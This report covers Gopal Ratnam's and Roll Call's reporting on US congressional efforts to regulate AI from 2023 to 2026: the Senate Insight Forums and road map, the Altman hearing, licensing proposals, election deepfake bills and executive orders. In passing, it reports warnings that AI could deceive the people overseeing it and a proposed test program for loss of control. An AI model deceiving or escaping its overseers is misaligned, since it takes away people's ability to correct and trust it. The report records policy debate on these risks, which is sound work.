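# Gopal Ratnam's reporting on AI legislation in Congress

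## Who Gopal Ratnam is and what he covered

Gopal Ratnam is a Washington journalist who covered technology policy for Congressional Quarterly (CQ) and Roll Call, two sister publications about the US Congress, when Congress was first trying to write rules for artificial intelligence. That effort included a series of closed-door Senate meetings in 2023, a bipartisan House study in 2024, and a dispute over whether federal law should override the AI laws that states had begun to pass. Most of the proposals failed, and news reports from the time are often the easiest way to learn what lawmakers wanted. Ratnam has since left both publications and works independently.

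### From the Pentagon to technology policy

Ratnam wrote about business and the military for years before he covered technology. He is from India, where he earned an MBA and worked as a business reporter for the newspaper The Hindu BusinessLine before moving to the United States in the mid-1990s. He also has a master's degree in journalism from American University in Washington. The firmest dates in his career come from Roush (2014), *Bloomberg reporter returns to DC bureau, is laid off*, a short item on the trade site Talking Biz News. Ratnam spent eight years at Defense News, a trade publication on the military, and left for Bloomberg News in January 2007, so he must have started there around 1999. At Defense News he covered defense budgets, national security policy and US arms sales to the Middle East and Asia.

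At Bloomberg he wrote about automobile and energy policy, then covered national security as a Pentagon reporter. He had been covering Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel and the growing US military action in northern Iraq when Bloomberg laid him off on August 18, 2014, the day he returned to the Washington bureau from two weeks of work travel. Most of the bureau's layoffs had come two weeks earlier, and his was apparently the last, according to Roush, who relied on unnamed sources.

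He later became a senior writer at Foreign Policy magazine and a contributing writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. CQ Roll Call, which publishes CQ and Roll Call, then hired him to cover homeland security and write its defense newsletter. In a staff memo that Adweek quoted, news director Steve Komarow called him "already a well-known name in Washington defense circles."

The Adweek item has no date, but the memo calls Komarow a vice president, and CQ Roll Call (2016) announced his promotion to senior vice president on December 14 of that year. Ratnam therefore probably joined before then. He had held two other positions after Bloomberg, so 2015 or 2016 seems more likely than late 2014.

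It is less clear when he changed subject, but he was writing about data privacy by April 2020. An undated biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Green party, describes him as a senior staff writer covering US policy and legislation on "a wide variety of modern technologies." It also says he reported from more than 20 countries and covered the war in Afghanistan.

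Roll Call listed Ratnam among its six senior writers in April 2024. By late December 2025, Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, described him as an independent journalist who had "previously reported" for CQ and Roll Call. He therefore left at some point in those twenty months, and Roll Call's May 2026 staff list does not include him. He still covers technology policy and national security, according to Tech Policy Press.

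### CQ, Roll Call and their readers

CQ and Roll Call share a newsroom but are separate products. CQ, founded in 1945, is a subscription service that offers a daily news report, a weekly magazine and close tracking of legislation, down to individual committee meetings. Roll Call started in 1955 as a newspaper for people who work on Capitol Hill, and anyone can read its website. The two became one company in 2009, and FiscalNote, a firm that sells policy data and software, bought it in 2018.

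CQ's typical reader follows bills for a living, as a congressional aide, lobbyist, trade association policy director, or federal agency official. In its recruitment notice *Staff Writer, Congressional Leadership*, CQ Roll Call describes its audience as "senior decision-makers on Capitol Hill," a marketing claim that is probably close to accurate. Subscribers also get access to the reporters. FiscalNote (2025) announced a series of live briefings, open only to paying customers, in which CQ and Roll Call journalists explain the latest developments. Roll Call's readership is less specialized. Its print circulation was about 30,800 in June 2017, and its website also draws people with no professional stake in a bill.

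The company has changed which stories are free and which are paid over time. Adweek's *Newsflash to Five Roll Call Scribes* described an older reorganization in which the company put five Roll Call reporters under a different editor and moved their work behind the paywall at CQ.com. Some of Ratnam's AI reporting is very likely behind that paywall too, so his stories on the open site are probably only part of his output.

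The owner, FiscalNote, employs the reporters who cover AI law and also sells AI products, which it markets as "AI-driven policy and regulatory intelligence." This gives it a stake in the subject, but it is not evidence that any particular story is slanted.

The stories reach a third set of readers through syndication. CQ Roll Call supplies articles to the Tribune Content Agency, which distributes them to paying newspapers and websites around the country. A regional paper with no Washington bureau can run a story about a Senate hearing a day or a week after it appeared in Roll Call, often under a new headline, with the reporter's name and a CQ-Roll Call credit at the top.

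Those credits help identify Ratnam's stories, because archived copies of Roll Call's stories from 2023 and 2024 lack bylines and he was not the only reporter there covering AI. This report attributes a story to him only if a syndicated copy, a reprint by a congressional office or a citation elsewhere names him. Otherwise, it credits Roll Call.

### How Congress makes law

Much of this reporting concerns bills at an early stage in Congress. Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber's leaders then send it to the committee that handles the subject, where most bills go no further because the chair never schedules a vote. If the chair does take up a bill, the committee meets to amend it in a session called a markup, then votes on whether to send it to the full chamber, or "the floor."

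A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority usually needs votes from the other party. Both chambers must pass identical text before the president can sign it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress dies and must be reintroduced. This is one reason members like to attach smaller measures to a large bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defense authorization.

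At a hearing, committee members question witnesses, who usually submit written statements beforehand, and nobody votes. Lawmakers use hearings to gather evidence, put executives on the record and, often, get television coverage. A committee can hold several hearings on a subject without ever writing a bill. Some documents also sound like legislation but aren't, including the AI "road map" that four senators published in May 2024, which only advised committees.

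A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies without going through Congress. The order can draw only on powers that the Constitution or an existing law already provides, so it cannot raise a tax or create a new crime. The president can use it to direct how agencies buy software, what reports they write or which existing powers they use, and those instructions can matter a great deal to companies that deal with the government. A later president can cancel the order with a signature, whereas a law stays in force until Congress repeals it, it expires or a court strikes it down.

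### Writing on technology before 2023

Two articles Ratnam wrote for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung in 2020, while on staff at CQ Roll Call, give a fair idea of his technology reporting before AI became its main subject. Both are about Covid-19 contact tracing, the work of finding and warning people who have been near someone infected, and both focus on the lack of a federal rule.

The first was Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Lack of privacy law complicates US debate over Covid-19 tracking*, published on April 14, 2020. State governments and app developers were rushing out tools to track the virus, but Congress had not passed a comprehensive privacy law after more than a year of deliberation. The Senate Commerce Committee had just collected written testimony on using big data to fight the pandemic. Its Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, wanted to know whether companies could remove identifying information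 from the data. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted assurances that law enforcement would never get the data. Three other Democrats had written to Jared Kushner, a White House adviser, about a Politico report that he was discussing a national surveillance system with technology companies.

The word "surveillance" may have caused part of the alarm. William Staples, a sociologist at the University of Kansas, told Ratnam that health experts use it to mean monitoring a disease, which is not how most people understand it.

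The article's main argument for a privacy law came from Graham Dufault of The App Association, a trade group. He said an American counterpart to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation could have reassured people that nobody would misuse data collected in a crisis. Trust mattered because the apps were voluntary. Dufault said developers could already follow the European rules but had more trouble with California's new privacy act, because the state was still working out the details. His members had an interest in one clear national standard, and a law alone would not have settled whether the tools worked.

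Ratnam put that question to Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Nojeim said that cell tower location data is too coarse to show that two people stood close together, that GPS is better, and that Bluetooth is probably the best. He saw little harm in using aggregate data to learn whether people in an area were staying home, but much more in disclosing individuals' movements.

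By November 18, when the second article, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Covid-19 tracing apps may see renewed push under Joe Biden* (2020), came out, Apple and Google had built a common system that dealt with much of the privacy problem. Phones near each other exchanged codes over Bluetooth. The codes contained no names or locations, and a server kept them for 14 days. If a user chose to report a positive test through the app, the state health department would match the codes and alert people who had been near that user.

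State borders still limited the apps. Fewer than half the states had one, and Florida and Texas did not. Many states with an app stored the codes on their own servers, so a Virginian exposed to the virus in California would never hear about it. The Association of Public Health Laboratories offered a national server to fix this, and ten states had joined, with five more on the way.

Ratnam also reported that use of the apps seemed roughly to follow party lines. In Virginia, then under Democratic control, 743,000 people had downloaded the app by early November, about 17.5 percent of smartphone owners aged 18 to 65. In conservative North Dakota, the figure was 3 percent of the target population. Two states are too few to establish a pattern, and one of his sources, Joanna Masel, doubted that downloads were the right measure. Masel, a University of Arizona biologist who advised on that state's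 app, said that 48 percent of people who tested positive in the places where it was available had it on their phones. Those places were two universities, so her figure isn't directly comparable with a statewide one, but it suggests that an app with few users overall can still reach many of the infected people in a close community.

Masel said that with no federal response at the start of the pandemic, Apple and Google had become the de facto regulators of what data the apps could collect. She advised the incoming Biden administration to set standards for the existing system rather than replace it with a federal app. Lawmakers would face a similar situation with AI a few years later, when the technology was already in wide use, states were taking their own approaches, and there was no federal statute on the subject.

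### Reporting and opinion

Most of the judgments in both articles come from the people Ratnam interviewed, but he sometimes added his own. He called a national effort against the virus "long-overdue," and he ended the November piece by writing that the new administration would have to give as much attention to the politics as to the technology. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung filed that piece under "Analysis" and other articles in the same series under "Commentary." The label fits because he explained a problem and drew a modest conclusion from his reporting, without campaigning for a policy. No known signed article gives Ratnam's own view of AI risk or AI regulation, either from his time at CQ Roll Call or since.

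## The Senate's AI forums and road map

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, began work on a framework for regulating AI. In May he met with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, to plan the next steps. The four became the Senate AI Working Group. Schumer wanted to move fast, but not so fast "that we do flawed legislation," BTPM (2023), a public broadcaster in western New York, reported. Over the next year the group held nine closed-door meetings, called the AI Insight Forums, and then published a 31-page road map for the Senate's committees.

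Roll Call published *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* on September 13, 2023, the day of the first forum, and *Senate AI 'road map' potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* on May 21, 2024, six days after the road map came out. Ratnam may have written one or both stories, but nothing confirms it. Even the syndicated copy of the second story on the website of the Ponca City News, an Oklahoma newspaper, has no byline.

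### The first forum

More than 60 senators came to hear over 20 guests, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and several union and civil rights leaders. Schumer told reporters afterward that when he asked whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, everyone in the room raised a hand. Roll Call gave as much space to the questions they had not settled. Opinions split on whether developers should need a government license for certain AI systems, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed. Schumer said some people also suggested testing, but "no consensus emerged yet."

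The executives committed to very little by raising their hands, since "a role" could mean anything from a voluntary standard to a licensing agency. Fortune (2023) reported that they had "loosely endorsed" regulation, which seems about right.

Musk compared the debate to the one over seatbelts in the 1960s. He said carmakers fought seatbelts for years although the data clearly showed that seatbelts saved lives, and he did not want AI companies to do the same. But he also described a slow process in which a group first studies the technology, officials propose rules, industry objects, and everyone eventually reaches a sort of consensus. The seatbelt comparison is weaker than it sounds, because nobody at the forum had similar data on AI.

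Young argued that without regulation, the incentives favor companies that release models to consumers quickly. He also said some companies were holding back advanced models until rules existed, though Roll Call did not name any. If he was right on both points, the cautious companies were at a disadvantage that only a rule for everyone would remove. Schumer made a similar case in remarks that his office published as *Schumer Delivers Remarks Outside Of The Inaugural Senate AI Insight Forum*. Even if the companies in the room policed themselves, he said, "rogue companies" would not, and would drag the others down.

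Schumer said one participant had proposed putting $32 billion into AI research that could do great good, such as curing cancer, but he did not say who. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the AI testing group Humane Intelligence and attended the forum, told Roll Call that it was Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO who had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The $32 billion figure reappeared in the road map eight months later.

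Roll Call also reported that the afternoon session dealt with health care and lost jobs, and that senators had discussed defending against fake political ads by watermarking AI-generated material so that people can identify it.

Roll Call's story left out some of the dissent. Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected to meeting behind closed doors, and that Rounds, one of the four hosts, warned that Congress was not ready to legislate. Roll Call's story also did not mention catastrophic risk, omitting Schumer's two references to "doomsday scenarios" that participants had raised.

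### The other eight forums

Neither Roll Call story describes the later forums. The fullest account is *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), which Tech Policy Press updated during the series using interviews with participants.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Opening session | 22 |
| 2 | October 24 | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | November 1 | Workforce | 15 |
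| 4 | November 1 | High-impact uses, such as lending and health care | 16 |
| 5 | November 8 | Elections and democracy | 18 |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency and copyright | 19 |
| 8 | December 6 | Long-term risk and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 |
| 9 | December 6 | National security | 21 |

That adds up to 165, the same total that Fortune (2023) reported, though a few people came twice.

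The guests often agreed on a general aim but disagreed on how to achieve it. At the fifth forum, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law cited two activists who made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to scare them out of voting by mail. He told Miller that AI would have let them target people more precisely and clone the voice of someone those people trusted. He wanted a federal law requiring tests of AI tools before and after release. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the wrongdoer in such cases is a person and that existing law still applies. The robocall case partly supports her argument, because the Voting Rights Act was enough to win it, but it doesn't resolve Hewitt's worry about scale.

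Guests at the sixth forum discussed who should be liable when AI causes harm, a hard question because one company may supply the training data, another may build the model, and a third may sell the application. Most guests thought that responsibility should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm, according to Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology. They disagreed about Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project argued that a chatbot does not qualify for that protection because it writes its own material. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted Congress to extend the protection to chatbots because he thinks they work much like search engines, combining a user's request with other people's content.

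At the seventh forum, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA wanted a federal right to control copies of a person's voice and likeness. But the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the studios, wanted stronger free speech protections before it would support a draft bill on the subject.

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to state a "p(doom)," the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would end in disaster. AGI is roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies that danger, gave a double-digit percentage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question because people will decide the outcome, not just forecast it. He also told Miller that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with money at stake. This was his impression,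 and he has long warned about the risk himself. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any of the session.

The ninth forum was probably the least balanced. Its 21 guests included two civil society groups and one union, alongside defense contractors and technology companies. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023), the majority leader listed "robust investments" in defense AI as a point of consensus. But the union's president, Matthew Biggs, had objected to calls for "big bets" on AI and asked for strict oversight of the spending.

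### The argument over closed doors

Criticism of the format started before the first meeting. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, complained that Washington was limiting who took part in the conversation. Axios reported that after the first forum, Warren told reporters that senators were sitting there and asking no questions, and called for an end to "special treatment" for big technology companies. Hawley wanted the CEOs to testify at open hearings instead.

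The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group responded in the road map that it wanted an "unvarnished" discussion among people who seldom meet, with senators as moderators. It intended the forums to complement public hearings, and every senator could attend. The group also published the guest list with links to written statements.

The format seems to have made people more candid. At the fourth forum, the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, praised his software's use in Ukraine and in finding child predators, and a labor leader countered that such tools also help employers watch workers. People in the room told Miller that the Clearview chief got a lot of time partly because guests could speak more freely than at a hearing. But outsiders know about the exchange only because participants described it to a reporter. The written statements show only what guests planned to argue, not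 how they responded to a challenge.

The guest lists became more balanced after the first forum, although the ninth again leaned toward industry. About 60 percent of the first forum's guests were prominent figures from technology companies. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. But the first forum was the one that most senators attended.

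### What the road map asked for

The working group published its road map on May 15, 2024. Most of its recommendations "encourage" a committee to consider, explore or review something, and few take a side.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group supported a comprehensive federal privacy law that would cover data brokers and limit how much data companies collect. It also wanted Congress to authorize the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. It held that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI.

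The road map was much vaguer about new duties for companies. The senators said committees should consider "whether there is a need" for clearer liability standards, and acknowledged that "some have concerns" about discrimination. They urged companies to test their systems and not to release any that fell short of industry standards, but proposed no penalty for releasing them anyway.

### The $32 billion

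News outlets reported the road map's largest number differently. Roll Call wrote that the group wanted at least $32 billion annually for AI outside defense. *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI*, an Associated Press story by Jalonick (2024), described the sum as at least $32 billion over three years.

Roll Call correctly reported the spending goal of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which was "at least $32 billion per year" as soon as possible. The group took the figure from the final report of the commission that Schmidt had chaired. Confusion about the figure may come from the commission's schedule, which was $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025, and $32 billion in 2026 and each year after that. The first three years would cost $56 billion. The Hill described the request as $32 billion by 2026, which fits the schedule but does not make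 clear that the spending would continue.

The Associated Press reported that the senators wanted emergency appropriations, a way to spend money outside the normal annual budget. Roll Call left this out but added that, according to Schumer, a similar amount could go to defense, though the road map itself has no defense figure.

Chowdhury's remark from the first forum shows that the number came from Schmidt, who cited his own commission's figure there. After the second forum, Schumer called it the minimum anyone had discussed, and Republicans agreed, according to The Hill. Roll Call reported the Schmidt connection in 2023 but did not mention it again in 2024, when it would have been more informative.

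### How people received it

Roll Call's story focused on the split between industry, which liked the plan, and civil rights groups, which mostly did not. Victoria Espinel, who leads BSA, a trade group for more than 40 software companies including Microsoft and Oracle, praised the plan's focus on innovation and its call for a privacy law.

Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who had attended the first forum, called the plan "scant on details." She was concerned about systems that already help decide who gets a job, an apartment or a place at school, sometimes in ways their developers cannot fully explain. She thought the senators had concentrated on investment that would help large technology companies, and said industry groups had pushed innovation hard in the forums. Rashad Robinson of Color Of Change, a racial justice group, said Schumer was "not taking AI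 seriously." Chowdhury, by then a science envoy for the State Department but speaking for herself, thought the group should have dealt properly with subjects including criminal justice, apps that track women's health, and fraud detection models in Medicare and Medicaid that harm people with disabilities.

Wiley's view was more mixed than Roll Call's quotations suggest. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reprinted a longer statement in which she called the plan "a first small step" and welcomed the bipartisan agreement and the attention to privacy and workers. She also wrote that the plan's focus on industry overshadowed real harms, so Roll Call did not misrepresent her main point.

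Roll Call used figures from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks lobbying, to show the extent of outside interest. The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023. They ranged from AARP, which represents older Americans, to the real estate company Zillow. The figures don't cover how much the organizations spent or what they wanted. The increase shows that many more groups thought Congress might act, but it doesn't show that technology companies shaped the road map.

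Schumer defended the working group by saying it had always meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. That fairly describes how the Senate works, but as majority leader he also controlled the floor schedule, which gave him more power over what happened next than "supplement" implies.

The harshest critics thought the delay was deliberate. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told Miller and Hendrix that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic." But committees were free to work in the meantime, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, had told Axios that the first forum was speeding up her committee's work. The critics can fairly say, however, that the group spent a year on the subject and produced no comprehensive bill.

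Chowdhury told Roll Call that the group was unlikely to advance specific legislation in an election year, with voters worried about inflation. She had expected little from the road map because it was written for senators, many of them facing reelection. "It's not regulation, it's not legislation, it's a guidance document," she said. The Senate Rules Committee did approve three bills on AI in elections on the day the road map came out, so narrow bills could at least get through a committee.

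### Whether it ignored extinction

Roll Call also compared the road map with a 2023 statement in which 350 researchers, executives and engineers, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Roll Call, the group also warned that AI could help criminals make chemical weapons, concentrate power in a few hands and deceive the people overseeing it. A year later, Schumer's report "made no mention of extinction risks," Roll Call wrote.

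That is literally correct, since the word "extinction" does not appear in the road map, but it is misleading. In its introduction, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among its reasons for forming. Its summary of the eighth forum says that guests "varied substantially" in their concern about "catastrophic and existential risks," and existential risk normally includes extinction. The group asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and develop a policy based on the answers. It also wanted them to consider rules that account for long-term risks, and to work out when the government should require testing before a model is released.

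This is all advice to study the problem, and it would not have required companies to do anything. Roll Call could accurately have made that criticism.

The story also includes no one who shared the worry about extinction. Robinson's line about not taking AI seriously directly follows the sentence on extinction, as if in response, but the rest of his statement is about bias against Black communities. Groups focused on extreme risk had published their own reactions. The Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, spoke at the second forum, called the road map "a good step in the right direction" but wanted binding rules. It also pointed out that AI company leaders had themselves warned of human extinction. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* was blunter. The group had already drafted a model bill for a federal office that would collect information on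 dangerous AI capabilities, and it complained that after a year of listening the Senate's leaders had no draft of their own.

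## Hearings, bills, federal agencies and state AI laws

By May 2023, before the forums and the road map, congressional committees were holding hearings on AI and members were introducing bills. Ratnam already knew the subject. In May 2019 he and Kate Ackley, both senior writers at CQ Roll Call, appeared in Roll Call's video *Is Artificial Intelligence the final frontier?* (2019), about common misconceptions and unsolved risks. He may also have written some of Roll Call's later stories on hearings and election bills, but this is unconfirmed.

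### The Altman hearing

In May 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should regulate his industry. Richard Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them." The main account is Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence*, which credits only Niels Lesniewski, a contributor.

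Altman said he feared AI could "cause significant harm to the world." He proposed a federal agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits, and said companies should present test results before releasing a model. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, thought existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could deal with part of the problem, but he wanted a Cabinet-level organization because he saw so many risks.

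Several senators were thinking about social media, and many of them regretted Section 230, the liability shield Congress gave internet companies in 1996. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," said Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told Roll Call he wanted it to be "abundantly clear" that people could sue AI developers. Altman said he did not think his industry could claim Section 230 protection, which conceded more than his general support for regulation did. Six months later, guests at the sixth Insight Forum were still arguing over that question.

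Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had a more local concern: how artists would get paid. She had asked Jukebox, an OpenAI music program, for a song that sounded like Garth Brooks, and it gave her a different version of "Simple Man." Altman said OpenAI was talking to artists and that there were many ways to pay them, but Roll Call did not report that he committed to one.

### Licensing developers or regulating uses

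IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, testified at the same hearing and proposed a different approach, "precision regulation," which would regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The riskiest uses would get the strictest rules. Companies using AI in those ways would have to assess its effects on the public, including bias. People would also have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

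Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model that one customer uses to suggest recipes and another uses to screen job applicants. IBM's plan would require little of the recipe business, but the employer, and perhaps its supplier, would have to test the hiring system for bias. Altman's plan would require the developer to get a license if the model was powerful enough, regardless of how customers planned to use it.

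Blumenthal and Hawley combined the two ideas in a plan they released in September 2023. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a new government body that would issue licenses for work on models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced. Companies would also need a license for "high risk" applications such as face recognition. To qualify, a company would have to test its models for potential harm before deployment. Afterward, it would have to disclose when things went wrong. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, listed licensing by an independent body as the first of the plan's five parts. The other four covered legal liability, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children.

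The best argument for licensing models is that some dangers can arise outside any approved use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had testified that July about AI's potential to help create biological weapons, and rules for hiring software or medical devices would not apply to someone trying to make one. But a regulator would have to decide which models need a license, and a threshold set at GPT-4's level would probably cover more developers every year as the technology became cheaper.

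Commercial interests could favor either licensing or rules on uses. A company as large as OpenAI could get a license more easily than a startup, while rules on uses would leave much of the compliance work to IBM's customers. *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework* (Kang, 2023) reported that IBM and Google had argued against a new AI oversight office.

Congress never enacted the licensing plan. By September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were promoting a bill for an Energy Department program that would test advanced AI and evaluate dangers such as loss of control.

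### Deepfakes in elections

Roll Call's *Drawing the line on AI-based deepfakes proves tricky for Congress* (2023) explained why election deepfakes, realistic fake audio or video of candidates, were hard to legislate on even though both parties feared them. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced a bill with Hawley and four other senators from both parties to ban "materially deceptive" AI-generated media about candidates for federal office. A candidate could sue whoever made or distributed the fake, but not the online platform that carried it. The bill exempted news coverage that clearly identified the material as fake, and protected parody and satire. In the House, Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, proposed only that political ads disclose their use of AI.

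Bill Hagerty, a Tennessee Republican, called the ban's central idea a "vague concept" that might cover photo software used to make a candidate look younger. Neil Chilson, a researcher at Utah State University, pointed out that makeup and studio lighting do that too. Larry Huynh, who led the political consultants' trade association, thought it was easier to distinguish harmless edits, such as smoothing a background, from making someone appear to say something they never said. Most cases probably are that clear. The word "materially" would help with the others, but a court would still have to decide what it covers, and a campaign might avoid lawful ads rather than risk a lawsuit.

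Ari Cohn of TechFreedom, a nonprofit that focuses on internet freedom, asked why the law should single out AI when campaigns have long edited footage deceptively by other means. He thought a ban would have a better chance in court if it covered only the two weeks before an election, when voters and watchdog groups might not have time to find out that an ad was false. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference supported a federal law against misleading fakes. She cited a 2022 Rand study in which between a third and a half of participants could not tell real videos from deepfakes.

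In January 2024, a robocall in a fake version of President Biden's voice told at least 20,000 New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. Roll Call's *States move to label deepfake political ads* (2024) reported in April that at least 39 states were considering measures on AI in campaigns. Most proposed labels rather than bans, which Megan Bellamy of the Voting Rights Lab attributed partly to fear of First Amendment challenges. Wisconsin had set a fine of $1,000 per violation, and Bellamy thought a campaign might gladly pay that for a fake that went viral. Florida's legislature had passed a bill with a penalty of up to a year in prison.

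Labels also depend on cooperation. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects deepfakes, told senators that bad actors "just aren't going to follow the rules." The robocall may already have been illegal. A task force of state attorneys general accused a Texas company of making the calls from a disguised number, possibly in violation of federal telephone laws from 1991 and 2009. But those laws offer little help against a fake video online.

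On May 15, 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills, according to Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024). Klobuchar's ban and a bill requiring disclaimers on AI-generated political ads each passed 9–2 on party lines, although Hawley and another Republican had co-sponsored the ban. The third bill, which passed 11–0, would require the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, to study AI and write voluntary guidelines.

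Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, said the first two bills covered far more than deepfakes and would "federalize" a matter for the states. But New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, had told a Senate hearing that states could not handle the problem alone and that "we need uniformity." Fischer repeated her objections on the Senate floor in 2024 when Klobuchar called up the ban. She warned that the bill would cover ads made with common editing programs, according to the Congressional Record.

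That Congress ended without passing the ban. Klobuchar reintroduced it, but the *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), from the Washington law firm Steptoe, showed no progress as of August. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, counted more than 30 states with laws on such ads and found that federal law still did not regulate them.

Congress had more success with sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent (Jackson, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill by Durbin that would let victims sue. Republicans like Fischer probably found these measures easier to accept because neither restricts campaign ads.

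### The House AI task force

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the House AI task force in February 2024 with 12 members from each party. Two Californians, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, led it. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) wrote in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* that the task force released its report on December 17, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Another summary lists 85 recommendations.

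The task force wanted Congress to regulate AI sector by sector and in small steps, according to Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a bank regulator, rather than a central AI agency, would handle AI in lending. This approach is closer to IBM's position than to Altman's. The task force also said Congress should identify which problems are new to AI, since existing law may already cover the rest.

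The House report covered more subjects than the Senate's road map, with chapters on farming, small business, financial services and federal preemption of state law. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reported that the task force also endorsed more than a dozen existing bills. But Jackson found both documents too general to settle the details of legislation. In May 2025, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, called its work "a great running start." At least eight congressional committees held hearings on related subjects in the first half of that year, but by fall Congress had not acted on most of either document's recommendations.

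### What presidents did without Congress

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). He had the most control over the government's own use of AI. On November 1, the White House budget office published draft guidance that would require each agency to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a strategy and assess the effects of its AI systems.

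Biden had less power over companies than over federal agencies. In his executive order on AI, he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for red-team testing, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave. But the institute cannot make anyone follow its standards. In *How Congress can secure Biden's AI legacy*, Turner Lee and Malamud (2024) wrote that the order's standards could be enforced only on federal agencies and warned that the next president could reverse them.

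One part of the order did bind companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents some power over industry for national security, to make developers of potentially dangerous systems share safety test results with the government before release. This was much weaker than licensing, since a company had to report its results but did not need permission to release its system.

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). This immediately ended the reporting requirement and work on proposed rules, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Shaundra Watson of BSA, the software trade group, expected some of the agencies' other work to survive unless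 they replaced it. Trump issued his own order on January 23 to promote American dominance in AI. Watson was at least partly right, since Jackson noted that later guidance from Trump's budget office still emphasized trustworthy systems.

Agencies also continued to adopt AI under their existing powers. The Food and Drug Administration began using a language model called Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and choose which sites to inspect. The agency that runs Medicare invited AI companies to help decide which treatments need advance approval, with clinicians also reviewing the cases.

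### One national rule or fifty

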